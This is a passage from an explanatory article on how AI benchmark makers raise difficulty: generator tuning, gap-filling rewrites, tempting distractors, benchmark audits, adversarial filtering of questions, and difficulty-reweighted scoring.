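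Li and colleagues would have needed a neutral rewrite of the same 70 questions to find out how much of the drop came from memorised originals. If scores had held steady on the neutral version and fallen on the harder one, the added difficulty would be the likely cause. Someone would still have to check whether that difficulty was mathematical.

### Aiming for a stated difficulty

Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Benchmark Design*, adjust the program that generates questions instead of rewriting finished ones. In one task, the program puts two particles on a square board, moves and turns them, and produces a question about where one of them ended up. The settings include the board's width (5 to 100), the number of moves, and whether the board itself can turn.

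The BeTaL system uses a "designer" model to choose the settings. The user states a target accuracy, ρ. The designer proposes settings, the program generates problems with answers, and a target model attempts them, reaching an accuracy of ρ̂. The designer then receives a summary of its choices and results so far and proposes new settings. After 10 rounds, BeTaL returns the settings with the smallest gap between target and measured accuracy, |ρ̂ − ρ|.

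Dsouza and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini as the target model and aimed for accuracies of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The table gives the average gap in percentage points on fresh problems, with GPT-5 as the designer. The random search in the last column reuses settings that worked well earlier.

| Task | BeTaL | GPT-5 asked once, without feedback | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles on a board | 5.3 | 45.3 | 8.4 |
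| Finding a sequence of arithmetic operations | 9.0 | 28.3 | 13.1 |
| Airline customer service | 13.2 | 23.6 | 21.3 |

Feedback clearly helps the designer. The advantage over random search is less certain, because each figure comes from three repeats and the confidence intervals are wide (5.3 ± 12.8 for the board task). The arithmetic search also used only 10 problems per round. At 50% accuracy, that gives a standard error of 16 percentage points, so a round can hit its target by chance.

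Tuning settings makes it easy to see what has become harder. On the board task, the designers chose larger boards and more moves for low targets, and cut the actions on the board to almost none for high targets. Board size and the number of actions look like radicals (features that change a question's difficulty) in a test of spatial reasoning.

The method still needs a good list of settings. When Dsouza and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1 invent settings for the airline task, it added how cooperative the customer is and whether the customer states preferences clearly. With these settings, BeTaL came within 1.7 points of the two harder targets in its best cases, though it missed the easier ones by up to 24 points. Coping with a difficult customer is a different skill from finding the right flight, though it may well belong in such a test. Hitting a target score doesn't show which of the two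 made the task harder.

Dsouza and colleagues also ran the tasks on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The scores differed from o4-mini's on some tasks, but the levels stayed broadly in order of difficulty. They take this as strong evidence that the tasks test fundamental abilities. It suggests that BeTaL wasn't just exploiting o4-mini's quirks, but an awkward answer format could make the tasks harder for all three models.

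BenchFill, the gap-filling method from Sun and colleagues, targets the middle of the longest stretch of the difficulty scale that has no items. In each round, it picks the four items closest to the target as "parents", and a language model rewrites each of them into four variants. The model receives the target difficulty and up to 16 nearby items with their difficulties, about half easier than the target and half harder. GPT-5.4 removes variants with wrong answers.

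Twelve models of very different ability then attempt each remaining variant up to 32 times. Sun and colleagues already know these models' abilities from the original benchmark, so they only have to estimate the variant's difficulty. The variants join the pool of possible parents, and the search stops after eight rounds or once a variant is within 0.01 of the target. The search is thorough, but filling one gap can take 128 variants and about 49,000 attempts.

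To test whether the feedback helped, Sun and colleagues compared BenchFill with best-of-N rewriting, which generates many variants without feedback and keeps the best. Both methods used the same language model, generated the same number of variants, and gave the model the target difficulty. Best-of-N chose its parent questions at random and showed the model no nearby items. They filled three gaps in each of eight benchmarks.

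| | BenchFill | Best-of-N | Ideal placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the total length of the three largest gaps | 32.67% | 17.52% | 35.06% |
| Average distance from the target difficulty | 0.005 | 0.048 | 0 |

Choosing good parents and examples therefore makes a real difference, and generating many variants is not enough by itself. The distance of 0.005 is probably too small, because Sun and colleagues used the same model runs to pick the closest variant and to report its difficulty. Some variants will have looked close by luck and would probably be further from the target in new runs.

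Some of the changes are very small. One item asks for the largest number of white rooks that fit on an 8 × 8 chessboard with 6 black ones, under a rule about which rooks may attack each other. BenchFill's version has a 9 × 9 board and 7 black rooks, which raises the estimated difficulty from 0.864 to 0.886. BenchFill also makes some questions easier. It, for example, turned a hard problem about a disk cut by 27 lines into a simpler one with 9 lines.

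Sun and colleagues also tested whether a new item helps to detect progress. They added one BenchFill item to each of three 30-question AIME sets and gave a model extra training meant to improve it on questions of about that item's difficulty. The model's gain was not significant on any of the original 30-question sets, but it was significant on all three 31-question sets. Calculated from the averages, the success rate on the added item rose by 72, 84 and 100 percentage points, which accounts for most of the gain in each set. An item of the right difficulty can thus reveal progress that the other questions don't detect. But a single item can't show whether the model got better at mathematics of that difficulty or only at that type of question.

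### Who checked the new questions

| System | Check of the answers | Check of the skill |
|---|---|---|
| RIDE | GPT-5 filtered the rewrites, and people corrected the final sets of 70 items | GPT-5 compared the 70 items with rule-based rewrites |
| ArenaBencher | GPT-4o checked every variant; three people found 96 of 100 GSM8K items correct | A language model judged 91% of items faithful to the original skill; the same three people judged 95 of the 100 faithful |
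| BeTaL | The generating program computed the answers | None reported beyond the choice of settings |
| BenchFill | GPT-5.4 checked every variant; at least three experts approved each of the 24 final items | None reported |

The experts checked whether each of the 24 BenchFill questions was correct. A correct question of the right difficulty can still test a different skill from the original, so benchmark makers who use the method also need to check that the skill hasn't changed.

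Of the four, only ArenaBencher had people judge whether the rewritten questions still tested the same skill, and only for GSM8K. They judged 95 of 100 sampled items faithful, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. The automatic checks are not fully independent, because GPT-4o described the skill, wrote the variants and verified them. If it leaves out a detail when writing a question, it may also miss the omission when checking it.

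Liu and colleagues show one such failure. GPT-4o correctly described the skill tested by a problem about distances as multi-step multiplication and subtraction. Its rewritten version passed the automatic checks even though it left out a time limit needed to answer the question and required division, which the original didn't.

### Harder questions on fewer topics

A benchmark can end up covering a narrower range of problems even when each new question is correct and tests the right skill. Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026) saw this in *InfoSynth*, where they had GPT-4o write new short Python programming tasks based on an existing set called MBPP. For example, a task to add up the numbers in a list became harder when the list could contain other lists. GPT-4o wrote easier, equally difficult and harder variants for one new set, and only harder ones for another.

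The six models they tested scored about 8 to 16 percentage points lower on the harder-only set than on the mixed set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, solved 57% of the harder-only set and 65% of the mixed set. Their standard method uses all three levels because the harder-only set also covered a narrower range of topics. They measure this range by converting each task description into a point, with similar descriptions close together, and calculating how widely the points spread.

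Part of the difference may come from their filter, which kept a task only if GPT-4o, having written it, also produced a solution that passed its own tests. The filter kept 539 of 1,002 tasks in the mixed set but only 219 of 1,007 in the harder-only set. (The paper labels these figures as the number removed, but its percentages are correct only if they are the number kept.) The filter removes broken tasks, but also sound ones that are too hard for GPT-4o.

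Garg and colleagues then tried to restore variety by keeping the harder variants that were least similar to existing tasks. All six models scored 5 to 13 points higher on this set than on the set selected only for difficulty. The more varied set was easier, so benchmark makers who select only for difficulty should expect to lose some variety. They can limit the loss by fixing the number of items per topic before they start.

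*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) searches for hard topics instead of rewriting questions. GPT-4 proposes topics within a field such as history and writes questions about them using Wikipedia articles. Because it has the articles, GPT-4 can write questions that it couldn't answer from memory, and the tested model must answer them without the articles. GPT-4 then uses the tested model's accuracy on each topic to propose new topics. Each topic must meet a threshold for importance, such as a minimum number of Wikipedia page views, to keep the search away from trivia.

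The best model's accuracy was 22% lower on AutoBencher's questions than on benchmarks written by people. Gemini Pro, one of the strongest models on existing history tests, did worse than some far smaller models on Fordism and the Permian extinction. ArenaBencher took its difficulty formula from AutoBencher, which also rewards topics on which models rank differently than older benchmarks predict. That makes sense in a search for unknown weaknesses, but for makers who want a harder version of the same test, a changed ranking, like that of the Llama and Mistral models on GSM8K, is a reason to check whether the test still measures the same skill.

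## Writing more tempting wrong answers for multiple-choice questions

The makers of a multiple-choice benchmark can lower its scores by changing only the wrong options, which test designers call distractors. This takes less work than any other way of making such a benchmark harder, because nobody has to solve a new problem and a language model can write half a dozen wrong answers in one request.

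The baker problem, whose answer is 68, could have the distractors 72, 76 and 14, each of which results from a different mistake. A solver gets 72 by forgetting the rolls sold, 76 by adding them instead of subtracting, and 14 by adding 6 and 12 instead of multiplying. "Purple" would be a poor distractor because nobody would choose it, and so would "five dozen and eight" because it is a second correct answer.

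### How much guessing matters

More options also leave less room for lucky guesses. A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly among m options on the rest can expect to score

k + (1 − k)/m

Going from four options to ten cuts the odds of a lucky guess from 25% to 10%.

| Answers the model knows | Score with 4 options | Score with 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 28% |
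| 50% | 62.5% | 55% |
| 90% | 92.5% | 91% |

The strongest models rarely have to guess, so more tempting wrong answers lower their scores very little. If a leading model's score falls sharply on the same questions, the model must be choosing the new distractors over the answer in the key.

Models seldom guess blindly, though. A model that can rule out two of four options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Adding six distractors leaves that chance unchanged if the model can rule them all out, but cuts it to 12.5% if it can't rule out any of them.

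Benchmark makers can measure the effect of new wrong answers by testing models on the same questions with the original options and again with the new ones. *MMMU-Pro* (2024), which introduced a benchmark of questions with images, tested models with about four options and again with about ten.

### Replacing wrong answers until a classifier can't spot them

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) used a program to choose the wrong answers for *SWAG*, a common-sense test with 113,000 questions. Each question gives the start of a video caption and four possible endings. In one question, a woman on a stage takes a seat at the piano. The correct ending is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys, and one wrong ending is that she sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll.

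When people write wrong endings, their habits of style can give the answer away, so Zellers and colleagues had a language model write them. Machine-written text has giveaways too, and they tried to remove these with a procedure called adversarial filtering:

1. The language model writes 1,023 wrong endings for each caption, and the program picks nine of them to start with.
2. The program splits the questions at random and trains a classifier on 80% of them to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
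3. In the other 20%, it finds machine-written endings that the classifier easily recognises. It swaps two per question for others from the pool that the classifier rates as more likely to be real.
4. It repeats this with new random splits until the classifier's accuracy stops falling. In SWAG, accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly the level of chance.
5. People compare the real ending with five of the remaining machine-written ones. They remove any that are gibberish or that they like better than the real one.

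The classifier used only stylistic features, such as length and word choice. Zellers and colleagues deliberately didn't filter out endings that are absurd in any context, such as riding a horse using a hose.

At release, five people voting together got 88% of a sample of questions right, while the best model scored 59.2%. BERT, a language model that Google released later that year, soon passed 86%.

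Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, investigated how BERT had done so well on SWAG. They trained and tested it on the endings without the captions, and it still scored 74.8%. It had learned to tell human text from machine text, which the filtering was meant to prevent. When they repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier, its accuracy never fell below about 75%, because SWAG's language model wrote so differently from people. When GPT, a stronger model from OpenAI, wrote the endings instead, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

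HellaSwag used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them. It also added passages from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles. On those passages, filtering lowered BERT's accuracy to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three, since longer endings contain more clues. HellaSwag uses two-sentence endings for these passages because they were easy for people but still hard for BERT.

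The human check mattered even more than in SWAG. People at first got only 60% of the video-caption questions right, because many of the machine-written endings were reasonable. After several rounds of replacing such endings and keeping the questions people agreed on most, they got 94% right.

On the finished HellaSwag, people scored 95.6%. The largest version of BERT scored 47.3%, the best of any model tested, even though the wrong answers had been filtered against it. The older model that had led on SWAG fell from 59.2% there to 33.3% on HellaSwag, so filtering against one model made the test hard for others too.

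### What a later audit of HellaSwag found

Zellers and colleagues wanted wrong endings that people would find ridiculous but the models of 2019 would fail to rule out. Such endings stop working once models can rule them out too.

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to inspect all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's public validation set. The model found that 85.1% of them have at least one wrong answer that is garbled or nonsensical whatever the question. One such answer is to improve the colour of a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" seats. The model also found multiple correct answers in 8.0% of the questions. Wrong answers had grammatical errors or typos in 68.6% of questions, compared with 24.1% for correct answers.

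A multiple-choice question is easier when one of its wrong answers is implausible. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored 64% on questions with an implausible wrong answer and 62% overall, which implies roughly 50% on the rest.

Chizhov and colleagues also tested ten models without the question text. On average, 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same. With "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text, in place of the question, the average was about 65%. All ten models got the same 18% of the questions right without the text.

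The 68% includes wrong answers that stayed wrong, and a model can reach the same answer in different ways with and without the question, so the figure doesn't show how often models ignore the question. Accuracy is easier to interpret. Qwen 2.5 32B, a mid-sized open model, scored 92% on HellaSwag when it saw the question and all four options, and 70% when it saw only the options. Random guessing would score 25%, so a large share of HellaSwag doesn't require the model to read what happened before the ending. Memorised answers are unlikely to be the main reason, because many wrong predictions also stayed the same.

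The figures of 85.1% and 8.0% are much less certain. Two people checked 100 of the questions, and they agreed on implausible distractors only 40% of the time. Gemini agreed with one of them 79% of the time and with the other 47%. The two people hardly agreed on which other options were also correct, a judgment that Chizhov and colleagues call largely subjective. The test without the question text is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of an ending.

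### From four options to ten

MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, was the standard test of language models' general knowledge until the best models all scored between 86% and 89%. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a harder version, MMLU-Pro, in three steps.

MMLU-Pro started with 13,937 questions from MMLU and removed the 5,886 that more than four of eight small models had answered correctly. It then added new questions, mostly from science and engineering, which make up 43% of the final 12,032. GPT-4 Turbo wrote six more wrong answers for each question, usually bringing the number of options to ten.

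Experts reviewed the answers, and Gemini 1.5 Pro searched for distractors that might be correct. The experts confirmed that 2,266 of these were correct and removed them. As a result, 17% of the questions have fewer than ten options, and the average is 9.47.

Scores fell by 16 to 33 percentage points. The table uses the formula above to estimate how much of the drop comes from fewer lucky guesses.

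| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | Drop in points | Drop from fewer lucky guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 72.6% | 16.1 | about 2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.7% | 35.4% | 27.3 | about 7 |

The rest of the drop combines the effects of removing easy questions, adding new ones and writing tempting or faulty distractors. In engineering, where 93% of the questions are new, GPT-4o scored only 55%. Wang and colleagues attribute the low engineering scores largely to the questions' long calculations. Testing models on the final questions with four options, as in *MMMU-Pro*, would show how much the six extra distractors contribute.

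The new version does have advantages over MMLU. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4 Turbo grew from about 2 points to 9, and changing the wording of the instructions moved scores by about 2 points instead of 4 or 5.

Reasoning step by step raised GPT-4o's score by 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro but by only 1.5 on MMLU. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that MMLU-Pro requires more reasoning. That may well be true of the benchmark as a whole, but the new calculation questions could account for the larger gain even if the distractors had no effect.

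*MMLU-Pro+* (2024) soon revised the benchmark again, adding questions with two correct options. Every model tested scored lower than on MMLU-Pro, and the paper treats this drop as validation of the harder test. But a model now has to know the subject and also recognise that two answers are right, so the drop doesn't show that the subject matter got harder.

### Faulty distractors in MMLU-Pro

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models as judges to look for faults in multiple-choice benchmarks, including up to 1,000 questions from each of MMLU and MMLU-Pro. In MMLU, 7% of questions had implausible distractors and 10% had a distractor that was correct. In MMLU-Pro, the figures were 17% and 22%.

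In one MMLU-Pro question, the solver has to work out how an element's atomic number changes after the element emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero", but one of the machine-written distractors, "does not change", means the same thing, so a model can solve the problem and still get no credit.

The two samples didn't necessarily contain the same questions, so some of the increase may come from the choice of questions. MMLU-Pro questions also have more distractors, about 8.5 on average compared with three in MMLU. If each distractor were as likely to be faulty as in MMLU, about 18% of MMLU-Pro's questions would have an implausible distractor and about 26% would have one that is actually correct. The audit found slightly lower rates of both.

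Individually, then, the machine-written distractors may be no worse than the originals. But adding them still makes a question more likely to be spoiled, because one distractor that is also correct spoils it. Makers who add six distractors would have to make each one about a third as likely to be correct to keep the share of spoiled questions the same.

The 22% is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' expert review of 120 of GPT-4o's errors. If GPT-4o split its choices evenly between two correct options in 22% of the questions, it would lose 11 points, which is about 40% of all its errors. The experts attributed only 2% of the errors to a wrong answer key, compared with 39% to faulty reasoning and 35% to missing knowledge. Either the judges flag too many questions, or the experts trusted the key too much.

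One of the 120 errors suggests that the experts sometimes trusted the answer key too much. The solver must find the annual interest rate when a buyer gets a $1,650 car by paying $50 down and a total of $1,840 in monthly instalments over two years. The key's answer, 14.4%, comes from an approximate textbook formula. GPT-4o chose 15.2%, and the experts blamed its lack of financial knowledge.

But the usual way of quoting a loan's annual rate, twelve times the monthly rate, gives 13.8%, which is closer to one of the distractors, 13.3%, than to the key. With compounding, the rate is 14.7%, which is closest to the key. GPT-4o's reasoning was wrong in any case, but when the options are this close together, the question mainly tests whether the solver uses the same convention as the key.

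### Can a model answer without the question?

Benchmark makers can catch one kind of bad distractor by deleting the question and asking a model to choose from the options alone. If it scores well above chance, the options contain clues to the answer. Winogrande, a test of common sense whose two options are single words, passes this check. Chizhov and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, scored 49.8% on it without the question text, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. On PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical knowledge, the same model scored 77.1%.

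A multiple-choice item can be sound even if a model answers it correctly without seeing the question. Balepur and colleagues give the example of a question about what belongs in a recycling bin, with the options used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates and leftover medicine. A model could pick the can because it is the only drink, a shortcut unrelated to the question. It could also notice that the other three are hard to dispose of, infer that the question is about recycling, and use what it knows about recycling to pick the can.

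To tell these apart, they had three strong models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer from the options alone and then guess the missing question. A judge compared each guess with the real question. An item counted as having a shortcut only if the models chose correctly but guessed a different question.

On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the models answered 83% of the questions from the options alone, but only 6% of the questions counted as having shortcuts. On HellaSwag, the figures were 84% and 14%.

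Chizhov and colleagues would probably consider 14% far too low for HellaSwag. A model that guesses the question correctly hasn't necessarily used that guess to choose its answer. For example, all four endings of a HellaSwag question may be about a man shaving, so a model could guess the situation correctly but reject three endings because they are garbled. The correction is more convincing for short factual questions, where the options reveal less about the question. For long endings, the true share of shortcuts could be anywhere between the two figures, so benchmark makers should report both.

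Benchmark makers can also check the lengths of the options without running a model. On HellaSwag, Llama 3.2 1B got 72% of questions right when the correct ending was the longest and 59% when it wasn't.

### A checklist from education

Teachers have long had rules for writing multiple-choice questions. Balepur and colleagues used a list of 19 that education researchers had applied to nursing exams. Several bear directly on distractors:

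- Exactly one option is the best answer.
- Every distractor is plausible and relevant to the question.
- All options are similar in length and detail, and fit the question grammatically.
- The correct answer doesn't repeat words from the question or combine elements of several distractors.
- Numerical options are in ascending order.
- No option says "all of the above" or "none of the above".

A language model judged each rule separately. Education researchers consider a question unacceptable if it breaks two or more rules, and by that standard 64% of the MMLU sample and all of the HellaSwag sample failed. This standard is too crude for AI benchmarks because it counts every broken rule equally. Numbers listed out of order are unlikely to affect a language model's answers much, but a second correct answer makes the score wrong. Benchmark makers can learn more from the result for each rule.

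Balepur and colleagues compared the judges with people to see how far the judges could be trusted. The table includes Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

| Fault | Best overall judge | Agreement with people | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | GPT-5 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Writing errors in AI benchmarks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 0.53 |
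| Writing errors in student exams | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 0.33 |

The 86% agreement with people on student exams is lower than the 93% a judge would have reached by never flagging anything, because writing errors were so rare there. About seven in ten of Gemini's flags on the exams were false alarms, based on a calculation from the published figures. The full audit used the best judge for each rule, which should have helped somewhat.

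Judges also differ from one another. Balepur and colleagues found that 18% of HellaSwag's questions had multiple correct answers, more than twice the 8.0% that Chizhov and colleagues found with a different prompt. Benchmark makers can use such judges to choose which questions a person should review, but shouldn't delete questions based on the judges' results alone.

### Writing errors, scores and repairs

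Balepur and colleagues ran ten models on 12 benchmarks. The models averaged 75% on questions that broke two or more rules and 83% on the others. On MMLU alone, the averages were 77% and 83%. The gap doesn't prove that bad writing causes the extra failures, because questions on difficult subjects may also be harder to write clearly. Testing the same questions before and after careful repair would provide better evidence.

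Removing the questions that broke two or more rules also changed the ranking of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, GPT-5 fell from first to second, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from second to fourth. When Balepur and colleagues instead removed the same number of questions at random, Gemini rose to second and Claude fell to third, so about half of each model's move had nothing to do with writing errors. A statistical test showed that the overall change in ranking was larger than random removal would produce, but the top two models were only 0.3 points apart on the remaining questions.

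Balepur and colleagues tested whether a language model could correct writing errors that another model had found. They gave questions from TruthfulQA to three models, along with a list of the errors in each question, and asked for corrected versions.

| Model | Questions with two or more errors, before and after | Questions with no errors after repair | Questions with a new error |
|---|---|---|---|
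| GPT-5.2 | 97% → 64% | 26% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet | 97% → 64% | 32% | 68% |
| Qwen 235B | 97% → 68% | 26% | 62% |

All three models improved the questions overall, but they introduced a new error in more than half of them. Some of these errors may be false alarms, since the same kind of judge counted them. The models had only one attempt and simple instructions, so a longer process might work better. Anyone who uses a model to repair questions should rerun every check afterward, including those the original questions passed.

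## Keeping only the questions that a chosen model gets wrong

The filtering in SWAG and HellaSwag kept each question and replaced its wrong answers. Benchmark makers can similarly filter whole questions by running a model on a large set and keeping only the questions it gets wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, screened submissions in much this way. Researchers call the model used to select questions by its errors the adversary model.

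The chosen model's score falls by design, so the drop is not evidence that the remaining questions take more skill. Other models' scores and the kinds of questions that remain are more informative.

### Filtering an existing set

AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", removes the questions whose answers are easiest to predict. It first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), as a version of SWAG's method that takes less compute because it doesn't retrain the adversary in every round. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) tested it on several well-known datasets.

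One of them was SNLI, a set of about 550,000 sentence pairs for a task called natural language inference. The solver takes the first sentence as true and decides whether the second follows from it, contradicts it, or does neither. AFLite works on such pairs as follows:

1. The makers train the adversary, here a 2019 language model called RoBERTa, on 10% of the pairs and set those pairs aside. The adversary then turns each remaining pair into a list of numbers.
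2. A program splits the remaining pairs at random, trains a simple classifier on one part to predict the label from the numbers, and tests it on the other part. It does this 64 times with new splits.
3. Each pair's predictability score is the share of its test predictions that were right.
4. The program removes up to 10,000 pairs with the highest scores, as long as those scores are at least 75%.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until fewer than 10,000 pairs qualify for removal.

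Simple classifiers may nearly always get a pair right because it contains a giveaway, such as a word that usually goes with one label, or just because it is easy. AFLite can't distinguish these cases. It removed a pair that described a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand, followed by "A man smiles." It kept "An older gentleman speaking at a podium", followed by "A man giving a speech." The answer key marks the second sentence of that pair as not following from the first, which many people would dispute.

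Filtering left 92,000 training pairs. RoBERTa, retrained on these, scored 62.6% on the filtered test pairs, compared with 92.6% on the original SNLI. It still scored 88.3% when trained on a random sample of the same size, so the smaller training set explains little of the drop. RoBERTa scored 71.4% when BERT was the adversary and 78.9% when the adversary was an older, weaker model.

AFLite clearly removed some questions that gave away their answers. A version of RoBERTa that saw only the second sentence of each pair scored 72.0% before filtering and 48.5% after; guessing would score about 33%. But people's accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have removed questions that were easy for legitimate reasons.

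Benchmark makers who know the giveaways can target them directly. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) compares AFLite with a filter aimed at six known surface cues in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Each filter cut the benchmark to 476 pairs of answers. A check based on those cues could still separate the answers somewhat in AFLite's version (0.603, where 0.5 is chance) but hardly at all in the other (0.528). The comparison favours the targeted filter because the check uses the same cues that this filter removes. AFLite is more useful against giveaways that nobody has identified.

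### Asking people to write until a model fails

The other procedure needs no existing set of questions. In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), a paid writer received a short passage and one of the three labels, and had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. The writer saw the model's prediction after each attempt and could make up to five attempts per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. At least two other people then had to confirm the label.

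One passage describes an Indian politician whose younger brother was a novelist. The writer stated that the politician had a brother who was a novelist and a politician. The model wrongly judged that this statement followed from the passage, which leaves open whether the brother was a politician.

Nie and colleagues ran three rounds, each against a stronger model that had also trained on the data from earlier rounds. The test sets contain only questions that the model was confirmed to have answered wrong.

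| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction and others |
| Training pairs | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test pairs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Share of statements that were confirmed failures | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Adversary's test score | 0% | 19.3% | 20.4% |
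| RoBERTa's score after training on all rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| XLNet's score after training on all rounds | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |

In rounds 2 and 3, each try went to one of several copies of RoBERTa, chosen at random, which is why the adversary's score isn't zero. It is still well below the 33% expected from guessing.

These models are tiny by current standards, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the last two rows show a ranking that depends on the adversary. RoBERTa beat XLNet, another model of the same period, on ordinary inference questions and on round 1, where the adversary was BERT, but XLNet scored higher on the two rounds in which writers had tried to fool RoBERTa.

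*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) used the same approach for reading comprehension, where the answer to each question is a phrase in a passage. Its dataset, AdversarialQA, has 36,000 questions, 12,000 for each of three models. BiDAF, the oldest and weakest model, got 59% of the writers' questions wrong, compared with 47% for BERT and 44% for RoBERTa. The questions that RoBERTa got wrong were also the hardest for people, who gave exactly the expected answer 59% of the time, compared with 63% for the questions BiDAF got wrong and 64% for those BERT got wrong.

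### What selection does to a score

An example with invented numbers shows how much selection alone can lower a score. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each of 800 questions correctly and a 20% chance on each of 200 others. It would score 80% on average on the full set. The benchmark's makers run the model once and keep only the questions it gets wrong.

| Questions | Number | Pass rate | Failed once and kept | Correct on a second run |
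|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 800 | 95% | 40 | 38 |
| Harder | 200 | 20% | 160 | 32 |
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 200 | 70 |

The model scored 0% on these 200 questions in the run that selected them, but it scores 35% in the second run, even though it hasn't improved. It failed 40 of the easier questions by bad luck in the first run, and it answers most of those correctly in the second. It also answers some of the harder ones correctly by luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A group chosen for its extreme results will usually have less extreme results when someone measures it again. A developer who released a barely changed version of the model could mistake those 35 points for progress.

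A second model might also score 80% on the full set, but with 200 harder questions that are independent of the first model's. The kept questions are a random sample for this model, about 160 easy and 40 hard, so it scores 80% again. The adversary scores 45 points lower on the new benchmark, even though the two models are equally good.

Real models share many weaknesses, so the gap will usually be smaller. Bartolo and colleagues measured both effects. Their adversaries gave the same answer every time, so the researchers tested for luck by retraining each one ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. The original adversaries got no answers exactly right, by design. The retrained copies got 12% exactly right for BiDAF, 19% for BERT and 16% for RoBERTa. Some failures were therefore accidents of a single training run, but most recurred after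 retraining.

Scores for BERT and RoBERTa, both trained only on ordinary questions, suggest that adversarial questions are unfair to the model they fooled. RoBERTa scored 31% and BERT 24% on the questions that had fooled BERT. On the questions that had fooled RoBERTa, RoBERTa scored 16% and BERT 17%.

### Eighteen adversaries compared

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested how much the choice of adversary matters. They used SNLI, MNLI (which is similar to SNLI but has more varied text), and two multiple-choice tests of common sense. They filtered the test questions of each dataset with AFLite 18 times, using a different model as the adversary each time, and then ran all 18 models on every filtered set.

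Stronger adversaries generally lowered all the models' scores further, although the weakest models' scores rose slightly on three of the datasets. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary, a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa. On the common-sense tests, most models stayed far above chance even with the strongest adversaries, perhaps because their original scores were further from perfect.

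The ranking of the models changed from one adversary to the next. On the common-sense tests, better models still tended to score higher, though their order was not stable. On SNLI and MNLI, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% when the adversary was strong, a range in which a few questions can move a model several places. Phang and colleagues do not determine whether the rankings changed because of a bias in the filter or because of the noise expected when every model is close to guessing.

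When models served as their own adversaries, nearly all of them dropped several places in the ranking, apart from the weakest, which had no room to fall. None rose, and noise can't explain this pattern. Phang and colleagues had trained the tested copies separately from the adversaries, so sharing a base model was enough to cause the drop.

The filter also left a higher share of questions on which people disagree. Five people had labelled each question in SNLI and MNLI, and on the full MNLI test an average of 88.5% of them chose the label in the key. Among the questions left by the strongest adversary, the average was 73.2%. The datasets' makers had required at least three of the five to agree, so the lowest possible figure is 60%. This means that for at least a third of the remaining questions, only three of the five people had chosen the key's label. Some of these questions may be hard,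 but others are probably ambiguous or mislabelled.

The rankings in *Judging by the Cover* changed less, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 under both filters. Its version of AFLite used a separate text-embedding model, so perhaps none of the tested models was at a special disadvantage.

### Correcting a score for difficulty

If selection changes only the number of questions at each difficulty level, reweighting the scores can undo its effect. In *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023) average a model's accuracy across the difficulty levels of the harder version, weighting each level by its share of questions in the original benchmark.

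They tried this on sets of small images, including CIFAR10 (photographs of ten kinds of object) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes). They measured each image's difficulty by earlier models' average error on it, and sorted the images into five levels. Half of each harder set was a random sample, and the other half was the hardest images available. They trained two kinds of network on these sets, a simple one and a stronger convolutional one.

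| Images and network | Score on the harder set | Estimate for the original mix | Measured on the original mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, convolutional | 69.1% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR10, simple | 26.6% | 33.6% | 33.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, simple | 57.3% | 74.3% | 75.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, simple, equal numbers of each garment | 65.4% | 78.8% | 75.0% |

The first three estimates are within a point of the true values. The last is off by nearly four points because choosing equal numbers of each garment changed which images appeared within a difficulty level. The method requires the images at each level to be a fair sample of the original images at that level.

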